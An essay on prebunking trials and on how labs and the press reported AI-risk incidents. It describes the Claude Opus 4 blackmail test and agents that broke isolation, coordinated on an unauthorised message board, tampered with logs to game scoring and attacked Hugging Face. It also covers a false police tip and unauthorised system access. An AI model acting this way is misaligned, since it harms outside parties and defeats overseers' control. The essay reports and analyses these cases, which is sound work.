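Google, its Jigsaw unit and Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, ran the largest prebunking campaign so far before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that the advertisements reached over 120 million people. The three 50-second cartoons, aimed at people over 45, covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking information out of context.

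In YouTube surveys of 304,565 people in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, viewers detected the techniques 1.53% more often than control groups did. Moonshot multiplied the gains by the number of people reached and concluded that over 1.5 million viewers had improved. This estimate assumes that people who ignored the surveys learned as much as those who answered them. The surveys also took place within 48 hours of the video, so they don't show whether the gains lasted for voters who saw it weeks before the election.

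*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the same videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over, three months after the election. Participants watched either one of the cartoons or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, assigned at random, and then saw a mix of manipulative and non-manipulative posts.

All three cartoons helped people rate manipulative posts as more manipulative than innocent ones, but only by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers found this improvement in only five of the twelve countries when they analyzed each separately. Viewers got better at naming the technique in manipulative posts, by 0.21 to 0.36, but they also began to find techniques in innocent ones.

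Viewers scored better on the study's measure of sharing decisions, mainly because they became more willing to share innocent posts. Their willingness to share manipulative posts hardly changed, and it rose slightly after the scapegoating video.

Moonshot says the survey estimate of 1.61% agrees with the YouTube figure of 1.53%. It got 1.61% by dividing the survey results by six, a rule of thumb for how much laboratory effects shrink outside the laboratory, so the agreement mostly shows that six was a reasonable guess.

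### The 806 people on Instagram

The largest effect comes from a trial on Instagram. In February 2025, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, which used a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as its example (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). Between one and ten days later, users could answer a single two-choice question about a headline. About 60% of the prebunked group answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the control group did worse than chance and the prebunked group slightly better.

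The quiz received 806 answers, half of them from a control group that had never seen the advertisement. The other 403 came from the 45,285 people who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached. Fewer than 1% of those 45,285 viewers answered the quiz.

The researchers couldn't assign people at random on Instagram, so they used users born in April, July or October as the control group. This was sensible, since birth month shouldn't affect how well people spot manipulation. But they kept only the most patient eighth of the people who saw the advertisement and didn't filter the control group similarly.

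People who watch half of an advertisement about emotional manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than people who scroll past, and some may already have known the answer to the quiz. It would have been fairer to compare them with people who had watched half of an unrelated advertisement. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection. They argue that the choice to answer the quiz affected both groups equally, but by their own figures 0.85% of the treatment group answered, compared with 0.34% of the control group.

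If the full 21-point effect is real and people who scrolled past learned nothing, the average effect on everyone shown the advertisement is 12% of 21, or about 2.6 points. The same calculation for YouTube, where roughly 18% of the people who saw an advertisement watched it for 30 seconds, gives less than one point.

The people who watched the video may have been more able or more motivated than the control group. If they would have scored 50% without it, its effect on them falls from 21 points to about 10, and the average effect over everyone falls to just over one point. Nobody tested them beforehand, so we can't tell whether 21 or 10 is closer to the true effect.

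### Why recognising, believing and sharing come apart

One of the YouTube test headlines described a sick pensioner who received terrible care after an enormous wait, with the alarming words in capitals. The wording is manipulative, but the event could easily have happened, so a reader who spots the emotional language still doesn't know whether the story is true. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledged that the manipulative posts in their experiments were not always false.

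Sharing is a further step away, because people share posts for many reasons besides believing them. A video can stop someone sharing a false post only if they share such posts by mistake, watch the video and then, before forgetting the lesson, come across a post they would otherwise have shared. Someone who shares false posts from habit or political conviction probably won't stop. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, think that few people meet all these conditions.

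Researchers tested prebunking on X in two preregistered trials, with their predictions published beforehand. In September 2021 and September 2022, they paid to show a 30-second video on emotional language to followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, and showed similar accounts a video about how children learn. The first trial had 100,000 accounts in each group and the second about 324,000. The researchers expected people who saw the prebunking video to post less angry and fearful material and fewer links to unreliable news sites.

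In the first trial, 0.47% of the posts with links in each group led to unreliable sites. In the second, the two groups differed little in how much anger, fear or sadness they expressed, and the few significant differences were the opposite of what was intended.

These trials don't rule out an effect of the video on sharing. For privacy reasons, X targeted only about 30% of the accounts the researchers had listed and filled the other places with users it considered similar. Only about a quarter of the targeted people saw the video. So at most 7.5% of the people whose posts the researchers counted had seen it, and nobody knows which ones. If the video had made those people post a fifth fewer unreliable links, the figure for the whole group would have fallen from 0.47% to about 0.463%.

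Roozenbeek and colleagues also reanalysed the data over different periods, from an hour on either side of the launch to the whole trial. Some periods gave statistically significant effects, sometimes in opposite directions. A less careful team could have picked one period and reported a success, which is a reason for caution when reading other field trials.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, avoided the targeting problem by building their own scrolling feed. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through part of the feed, watched either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, and carried on scrolling. The researchers did not ask them to look for manipulation.

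When the feed contained real posts from X, the video had almost no effect on what people liked or shared. This result is hard to interpret, because an emotional post about a real event may deserve sharing. The third experiment used the invented posts from the original laboratory studies, including some that used other techniques, such as personal attacks. Again the video did not reduce sharing. Only in the last experiment, where all the manipulative posts used emotional language, did the video reduce sharing of those posts. The reduction was 0.16 standard deviations, close to the original laboratory result of 0.21.

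So people can apply the lesson when their surroundings remind them of it, but mostly don't when they have to remember it themselves. One clear result to the contrary comes from *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), a British experiment with 2,430 people that used real misinformation on a simulated platform. Prebunking reduced engagement with the misinformation more than labelling posts as false did.

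### Does prebunking make people doubt true claims?

A video that teaches people to look for tricks may lead them to find tricks that aren't there. The YouTube and Instagram trials could not have detected this, because every headline in their quizzes used a manipulation technique. A viewer who concluded that all headlines are emotionally manipulative would have answered every emotional-language question correctly.

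The European survey did include innocent posts. After each of the three long videos, viewers were less likely to say correctly that these posts used none of the listed techniques, by 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations.

The study's headline measure, "technique discernment", is the share of manipulative posts a person labelled correctly minus the share of innocent posts they labelled correctly. Someone who got everything right would score zero, and someone who saw scapegoating in every post would get the highest possible score. The reported gains of 0.20 to 0.38 therefore count false alarms as improvement.

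Judging by the published spread of scores, the scapegoating video raised correct answers by roughly 14 percentage points on manipulative posts and lowered them by roughly 8 on non-manipulative posts. Viewers would judge more posts correctly overall only if more than about a third of the posts they saw used scapegoating, which is probably a higher share than in most people's feeds.

The results were less discouraging when people rated posts instead of labelling them. People who had watched the videos rated the innocent posts as no more manipulative than the control group did. Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers on the multiple-choice list, such as "appeal to conflict", confused people who had just learned a single term. Moonshot concluded that the videos had not made people distrust accurate information, which is consistent with the ratings but not with the labels.

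*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that also conflicts. In a reanalysis of prebunking games, players became more sceptical but no better at telling true news from false. A meta-analysis did find that people got better at this, and in one trial prebunking helped only alongside a reminder to think about accuracy.

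Their own experiment, led from Duke University and published in October 2026, was built to separate the two effects. They first sorted 214,646 fact-checked claims by the persuasion strategies they used, such as appeals to authority or fear. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups:

- no briefing
- a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false
- a prompt to think about accuracy
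- a lesson on the strategies, with practice on three claims
- the lesson and the reminder together

Each participant rated 20 claims for believability from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and an AI model had written the other 13.

The lesson with the reminder widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. It helped with claims on subjects people said they knew little about, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 points on familiar subjects.

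Belief in true claims was nearly identical in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09. This is good evidence that the lesson did not breed general distrust, though a lesson with little effect on average is unlikely to do much harm either. About 85% of people in the groups with a lesson finished, compared with 92% in the other groups, so less motivated people may have dropped out.

The reminder made a clearer difference to AI models. When Guo and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without it, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, the model rated true claims higher and false claims lower. A lab that instructs its chatbot to watch for manipulation should probably include a similar sentence.

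### How long the effect lasts

In the YouTube trial, half of the people who answered did so within about 18 hours of seeing the video, and the researchers could not follow them for longer. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite later research in which the effect of the emotional-language video, even on people's ability to recognise the technique, wore off within 48 hours. They say the effects of prebunking games and quizzes last from several days to weeks.

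The Instagram result looks very different. Five months after the advertisement, 66% of the prebunked group and 44% of the control group answered correctly, a gap of 22 points. If this is right, the effect of a 19-second advertisement lasted about 75 times as long as that of a longer one.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single short lesson is easier to remember than several, and cite research in which memory strongly predicted how fast the effect faded. That could explain part of the result, but self-selection is a simpler explanation. If the people who watched the advertisement were already better at spotting emotional manipulation, they would still be better at it five months later, whether or not they remembered the video. The second time, 244 people in the prebunked group answered, compared with 432 in the control group, and they were probably not the same people as in February.

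The European survey offers weak evidence against a lasting effect. People who remembered seeing one of the videos in the previous three months were more confident than others that they could detect manipulation, but were worse at detecting it. This doesn't prove that the campaign had no lasting effect, because people who recall an advertisement may differ in many ways from people who don't.

Researchers hope that boosters, meaning short repeats of the lesson, will slow the decay. Maertens and others reported in 2025 that boosters aimed at memory make resistance last longer. The European campaign's 20-second "boosters" are not evidence for this, because each person in the survey saw only one video, so most who saw a booster were seeing the lesson for the first time. The short videos improved recognition of the techniques, but only one of the three helped people rate manipulative posts as more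 manipulative than innocent ones.

A quiz immediately after the lesson may also help. Wang and colleagues note evidence that prebunking works less well without one. The quiz makes people practise, so a trial that includes one may overstate the effect of an advertisement alone.

### What a lab can take from the trials

None of these trials tested a company warning people about claims against itself. The videos taught viewers to recognize general manipulation techniques, and their makers had nothing to gain if a viewer disbelieved a particular story, whereas a lab would. A lab's own warning would therefore probably have a smaller effect than those measured in these trials, which were already small.

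The European campaign comes closest to an AI lab prebunking false claims about its own systems, because it sent viewers to a Google web page. But it warned them about election tactics, and it had partners such as the news agency AFP.

Google's involvement also matters because the company develops AI models itself. Jigsaw helped design the YouTube videos and paid for the Instagram study, and Google employees co-wrote the YouTube, European and X papers. The researchers still published unwelcome results, including the missed threshold on YouTube and the two failures on X. Wang and colleagues, a team from Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, reported the least favourable results.

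YouTube's owner also has an interest in the idea that misinformation should be fought by teaching viewers rather than by changing what its algorithm shows them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) compared prebunking with changes to the feed in a simulation of the Italian debate on Twitter. Prebunking at its measured strength slightly reduced sharing but didn't change how far users were divided into separate audiences. A chronological feed reduced that division. The simulation covers all political and news posts, not just false ones, so it doesn't show which approach stops more falsehoods.

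The trials are more encouraging about whether a lab can prebunk a specific claim. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* compared a video that refuted false facts, one that exposed rhetorical tricks and one that did both. All three made people better at identifying misinformation, less willing to share it and more willing to be vaccinated, with no significant difference between the videos. A warning about forged ban notices might therefore work about as well as a general lesson on forgery, and it would be easier for a lab to write.

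Taking information out of context, a common fault in headlines about safety tests, was among the hardest manipulation techniques to teach viewers to recognize. People in the European survey identified it in only 36% of the posts that used it, and the video made them less confident that they could detect it. The video also made them more likely to see manipulation in posts that contained none, so a lab that taught readers to look for this technique might lead some of them to dismiss a fair report of an alarming safety test.

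A lab could run a better trial than any of these. It can randomly choose which of its users see a warning, and unlike the researchers on X, it would know who had seen it. A week later it could show users both a forged notice and a genuine one and ask which is real, so that users could not score well by distrusting everything. Some users should get the warning from the company and others the same warning from an independent fact-checker, to measure how much the sender matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement on a score of 50%, the lab would need about 1,600 people in each group. For a two-point improvement, which may be more realistic, it would need nearly 10,000.

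## How corrections affect public understanding of AI risk

People understand AI risk accurately when they reject false claims about it and accept true ones. A correction can remove a false alarm while weakening a justified concern. A lab has less reason than a fact-checker to notice the second effect, because the lab benefits from both.

A correction can reduce belief in a false claim without leaving the public better informed, because it can also reduce belief in a true one. Suppose 100 people read a frightening story about an AI model in a safety test. The story makes a false claim, that the model hurt somebody, and a true one, that it behaved dangerously in the test. If 60 people believe each claim, 40 are right about the false claim and 60 about the true one, which makes 100 correct judgements out of 200. The lab then says "it was only a test", and the number who believe each claim falls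 to 20. Now 80 people are right about the false claim and 20 about the true one, so the total is still 100. A survey covering only the false claim would make the correction look very successful.

If the lab had also explained what the test found, belief in the false claim might have fallen only to 30 people in 100, while belief in the true one stayed at 60. That would make 130 correct judgements, 70 about the false claim and 60 about the true one. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured belief in both true and false claims after a lab's correction.

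### The chatbots that invented a language

In June 2017 Facebook's AI researchers published work on chatbots that learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots had drifted from English into lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me", so the researchers changed the experiment to make them use English. At the end of July, several news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the system down because the bots were talking in their own language. Britain's Sun asked "Are machines taking over?", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

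Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied on Facebook on 31 July. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers had studied invented languages for decades. Netimperative quoted a longer version, in which he added that if changing an experiment counted as "shutting down AI", every AI researcher did so whenever they stopped a program. This was a fairly good refutation. The reporter who first wrote about the bots agreed that Facebook had only reprogrammed them, though he thought the researchers had "probably" switched them off briefly to do it.

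Facebook issued no statement about the shutdown story, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017), although a spokesperson told eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers hadn't set out to study the invented language. Four years later, Sorokopud (2021) found in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* that posts repeating the story beside pictures of scary robots were still getting hundreds of interactions.

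The argument over the supposed shutdown of Facebook's negotiation bots in 2017 drew attention away from a more interesting result. The bots had learned to feign interest in an item they didn't need so that they could later trade it for one they did. This is a small, harmless case of an AI system learning to deceive because it got better deals that way. Someone who concluded from the rebuttals that the whole episode was nonsense would have been right about the shutdown but unaware that the bots had learned to deceive.

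### Claude and the engineer's affair

The 120-page system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 describes a test that became perhaps the best-known AI safety experiment. Testers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

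In the passage that Willison copied, Anthropic reported that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement didn't. When the model had a wider range of options, it showed a "strong preference" for ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Claude would choose to threaten a person under pressure that its testers had designed, but the claim that it blackmailed anybody is false, and the 84% figure doesn't measure how often it threatens users. Anthropic also concluded more broadly, as quoted by Quartz, that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself.

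Many headlines didn't mention that the scenario was fictional. Ynet's was *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, and The Decoder's described Claude blackmailing an engineer after learning that it might be replaced. PC Gamer put the 84% blackmail rate in its headline and the context further down. The articles themselves were clearer about the fiction, and Fortune (2025) mentioned the "fictional test" in its opening summary.

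Some outlets made a subtler error by reporting that the blackmail result had led to Opus 4's risk rating. This made the test look like an emergency. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that Anthropic had rated the model Level 3 on its four-point scale largely because of concerns about nuclear and biological weapons.

The misreading also lasted. The tests attracted attention again when Anthropic's policy chief, Daisy McGregor, described them, and Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* had to explain again that the results came from controlled experiments. In May 2026, a year after the system card, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *‘Maybe me too’* that Claude had "blackmailed users as part of an experiment", although the experiment had no users and the engineer it blackmailed was fictional.

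### Anthropic's explanation of the cause

Rogelberg reported Anthropic's new explanation of why Claude had attempted blackmail. The company believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, the company also said that later models "never" blackmailed anyone. It said they behaved better after training on examples of ethical reasoning, positive stories about AI, and the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

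Anthropic wrote "we believe" when it explained that Claude had learned to blackmail from science fiction, but the headline made this sound more settled than it was. The explanation can also sound like an excuse, and Elon Musk half-seriously accepted some of the blame. But Anthropic chose the training text and released the model, so it is still responsible for the fault even if the explanation is right.

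Reassuring claims about AI risk need as much checking as frightening ones. Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and newer model, in none. However, Anthropic had warned in Haiku 4.5's system card that the model often remarked that it was being tested in these scenarios, and wrote of its behaviour there that "we do not trust it to be representative" of real extreme situations. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test.

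An accurate summary would be that newer Claude models don't blackmail anyone in this test, and that some of them can tell it is a test. Anyone who heard only the first part would reasonably be reassured, but probably more than the evidence justifies.

### Did publishing the context help?

Anthropic published the fictional set-up with the result, which improved the articles but did little for the headlines. Axios, Fortune, PC Gamer, Quartz and Ynet all described the set-up in their text, and they could do so on the first day because they already had the details. If someone had leaked the 84% figure without the emails or the instructions, reporters would have had to wait for a statement from Anthropic, which would have sounded like an excuse. This comparison is partly guesswork, since Anthropic did not withhold the details.

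The context was still in the middle of a very long document that few members of the public would open. Anthropic had also titled the subsection "Opportunistic blackmail", which could almost serve as a headline. If the title had included the word "fictional", more of the coverage might have used it too, though Rogelberg's article suggests that a year of explaining wasn't enough for everyone.

"It was only a test" is true and corrects the false belief that Claude threatened a real person, but it can also suggest that the result doesn't matter. Anthropic ran the test because it can't wait for a real case. In a follow-up to its work on such scenarios, Anthropic wrote that it aims to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards.

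### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". His recent example was an attack about a week earlier, in which a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would wipe out humanity. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, also mentions that somebody shot 13 times at the house of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre.

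These attacks are a good reason to choose words carefully, but they are not evidence about whether a warning is true, since a true warning can also have terrible consequences. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar complaint in July 2017, days before the chatbot story spread, when he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" "pretty irresponsible". He may have been right about some of them, but a speaker can call a warning irresponsible without saying which part of it is wrong.

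Lehane also argued, with better support, that extreme predictions had failed to come true. Angelo cites a survey of 6,000 executives, published that February, in which the vast majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations. This is some evidence against forecasts that office jobs would vanish within a year or two. It isn't evidence about what a model does when testers threaten to replace it, and anyone who treats both kinds of warning as doom talk will discount test results because someone else's forecast about jobs was wrong.

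Other critics think the warnings are marketing. Angelo suggests that dramatic talk about jobs may help to justify the companies' valuations. David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suit it. The marketing theory explains forecasts better than test results. A forecast that a product will replace half of an office's staff is a sales pitch to employers, whereas a test result showing that it threatened an engineer mostly advertises a defect, though it also hints at the product's capability.

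In this dispute, OpenAI benefits if the public calms down, and Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful and the company is unusually candid. Outsiders can't measure either motive, and neither motive would change how often the model blackmailed anyone in the test.

Safety researchers reply to Lehane that companies must keep reporting what their models do, even if newspapers misreport it. They worry partly about incentives. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, says it wants to reduce the "disincentives for voluntarily sharing important information" about misalignment. A lab that gets a year of bad headlines for one test has a reason to run fewer tests or publish fewer results. The public would then hold fewer false beliefs about safety tests, but mainly because it had heard less about them.

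Four months after Lehane's remarks, OpenAI itself called an incident involving its agents a "warning shot" for the world.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from beginning to end. The company did not know which model was responsible and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an unrestricted open one. Both suggestions were reasonable, but they implied a human attacker. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

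In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and the incident unprecedented. Reporters pressed for more, but Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman avoided questions at a media round table because the company was still investigating. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its post.

The full accounts came out on 26 August, five weeks after the first account. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The table compares OpenAI's first post with what the public knew by 26 August.

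| Question | OpenAI on 21 July | Known by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | Not stated | About 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack (METR) |
| Did they cooperate? | Not mentioned | Yes, on a message board that they had set up without permission (METR and OpenAI) |
| What were they after? | The solutions to the test | Mainly information about how the test was scored (METR) |
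| Were there earlier signs? | Not mentioned | Staff had seen some of this behaviour in late May (OpenAI) |

The first post wasn't false, and OpenAI may not yet have known most of what it left out. Its weakest sentence began "All evidence suggests" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, which was a very confident claim to make when the investigation was only days old. The August accounts are closer to each other. OpenAI still named looking up solutions as a main driver of the attack, but explained that many agents already had the answer. Those agents carried on because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had got it.

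The word "hyperfocused" suggests an overeager student who steals the answer sheet. METR's findings suggest hundreds of students working together to learn how their exams are marked so they can fool the examiner. That behavior should worry anyone who relies on tests to judge whether a model is safe. The July version gave people a milder picture than the evidence later supported.

International coverage used the blunter word "rogue", as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The word is roughly accurate, because METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. A press officer might still have wanted to object, since "rogue" evokes films and doesn't appear in OpenAI's post, but it was better that OpenAI didn't do so publicly.

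The agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but their target was mostly the automatic scoring system. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigating team, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This also gave people a reason to reject the more frightening interpretation that the agents were plotting against their human overseers.

Hugging Face and everyone else were left guessing about the attacker for five days before OpenAI's disclosure. The public then went another five weeks without the facts about cooperation. Some of that delay was useful, because a final account in July would have contained more mistakes. METR started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, but by mid-August it had about 1,300 and had substantially expanded and revised its report.

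The harmful delay happened inside OpenAI. In late May, staff noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but OpenAI says the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't recognise the significance of this. They repaired the faults they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents set up a new message board within days. A shared internal record of odd behaviour, unlike a better press statement, might have changed this.

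### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have information about an unsolved killing. The police found out on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They confirmed from the website's records that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

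Two days after that call, the police issued a statement and Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and other incidents. Anthropic wrote that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". The police wrote that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

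"Minimal real-world impact" is a fair description of what happened, since no detective seems to have wasted any time on the tip. But the impact was small because the tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic had nothing to do with that. A similar form on a site with a weaker filter might have sent an officer to somebody's door. The description is therefore a poor guide to what could happen next time, and a reader who accepts it could come away too relaxed.

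The delay in telling police about the false tip was also easy to misread. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported the police's complaint that Anthropic hadn't told them for months. This is accurate, but it can sound as if Anthropic knew and kept quiet. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that the company only discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If that is right, most of the delay was a failure to notice, which reflects better on Anthropic's honesty but worse on its monitoring. A company defending itself would naturally stress the honesty.

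As with Hugging Face, the headlines were stronger than the lab's wording. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) uses "break into", which doesn't fit a public tip form. The phrase fits some of the other cases better, because Anthropic reported that Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data. Readers can learn from Anthropic's own word, "unintended", that the company didn't want these actions, but very little about what Claude did. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) added that the disclosure had prompted a White House directive to AI firms, while the Associated Press story in Fortune mentions only that Anthropic had briefed the White House.

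Anthropic could have avoided part of this by opening with a plainer sentence, such as "Claude sent a false tip to a police website, nobody acted on it, and we didn't notice for over two months." That sentence would have led to an unpleasant headline, but the police statement led to one anyway.

### Independent review as a check

The evidence of what a model did in a test is in the lab's logs, so either the public takes the lab's word for it or someone outside the lab reads the logs.

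METR's investigation shows how much an outside review can add. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, received transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and interviewed nine staff members. Anyone can now check rumours about the attack or statements by OpenAI against a document that OpenAI didn't write.

The check has gaps, though. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how well OpenAI had investigated itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

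The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

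METR's report confirms the claim that the agents worked together, but it can't settle claims that they got hold of ChatGPT users' data, because the extent of the breach was outside its scope. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customer data, and it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public mostly has to trust the company on this. Fake accounts were spreading this kind of claim about leaked ChatGPT data in 2025. Some readers of METR's report wanted investigators with powers like those of American air crash investigators, and a law requiring companies to let them in after serious incidents.

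Companies can also be wrong about themselves in good faith. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, added that two of the organisations hadn't noticed. That headline overstated the escape. The test environments were misconfigured, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so they were already partly open. But Anthropic's count was too low. It had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported in September that a wider scan had found a fourth, from January. If someone had claimed in August that there were more than three, Anthropic could have sincerely denied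 it and been wrong.

Public lists of incidents may help people notice such cases, but they can't settle disputes if nobody has checked the entries. The OECD entry is a machine-written summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. Such reviews have a precedent. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of sabotage by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report, so readers could see where the reviewers agreed without relying on the company's summary.

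Outside reviews like METR's, which took about four weeks even with a cooperative company, are too slow to answer a rumour that peaks in two days. They would work better if they were already published when a rumour started, so that a lab could reply with a link and a date. A public log of incidents would also make a lab's silence less suspicious, because reporters could look up claims it hadn't answered. If the lab left out embarrassing incidents, though, the log would make its denials seem more credible than they should, so outsiders need to be able to check for omissions.

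The affected organisations can do some of that checking. Philadelphia police confirmed the false tip from their own records, and Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events before it knew who was responsible. Anthropic's October report makes this harder because it does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to keep the names from the public, but Anthropic could still give the names to an outside reviewer, who could contact the organisations and publish whether their records match the company's account.
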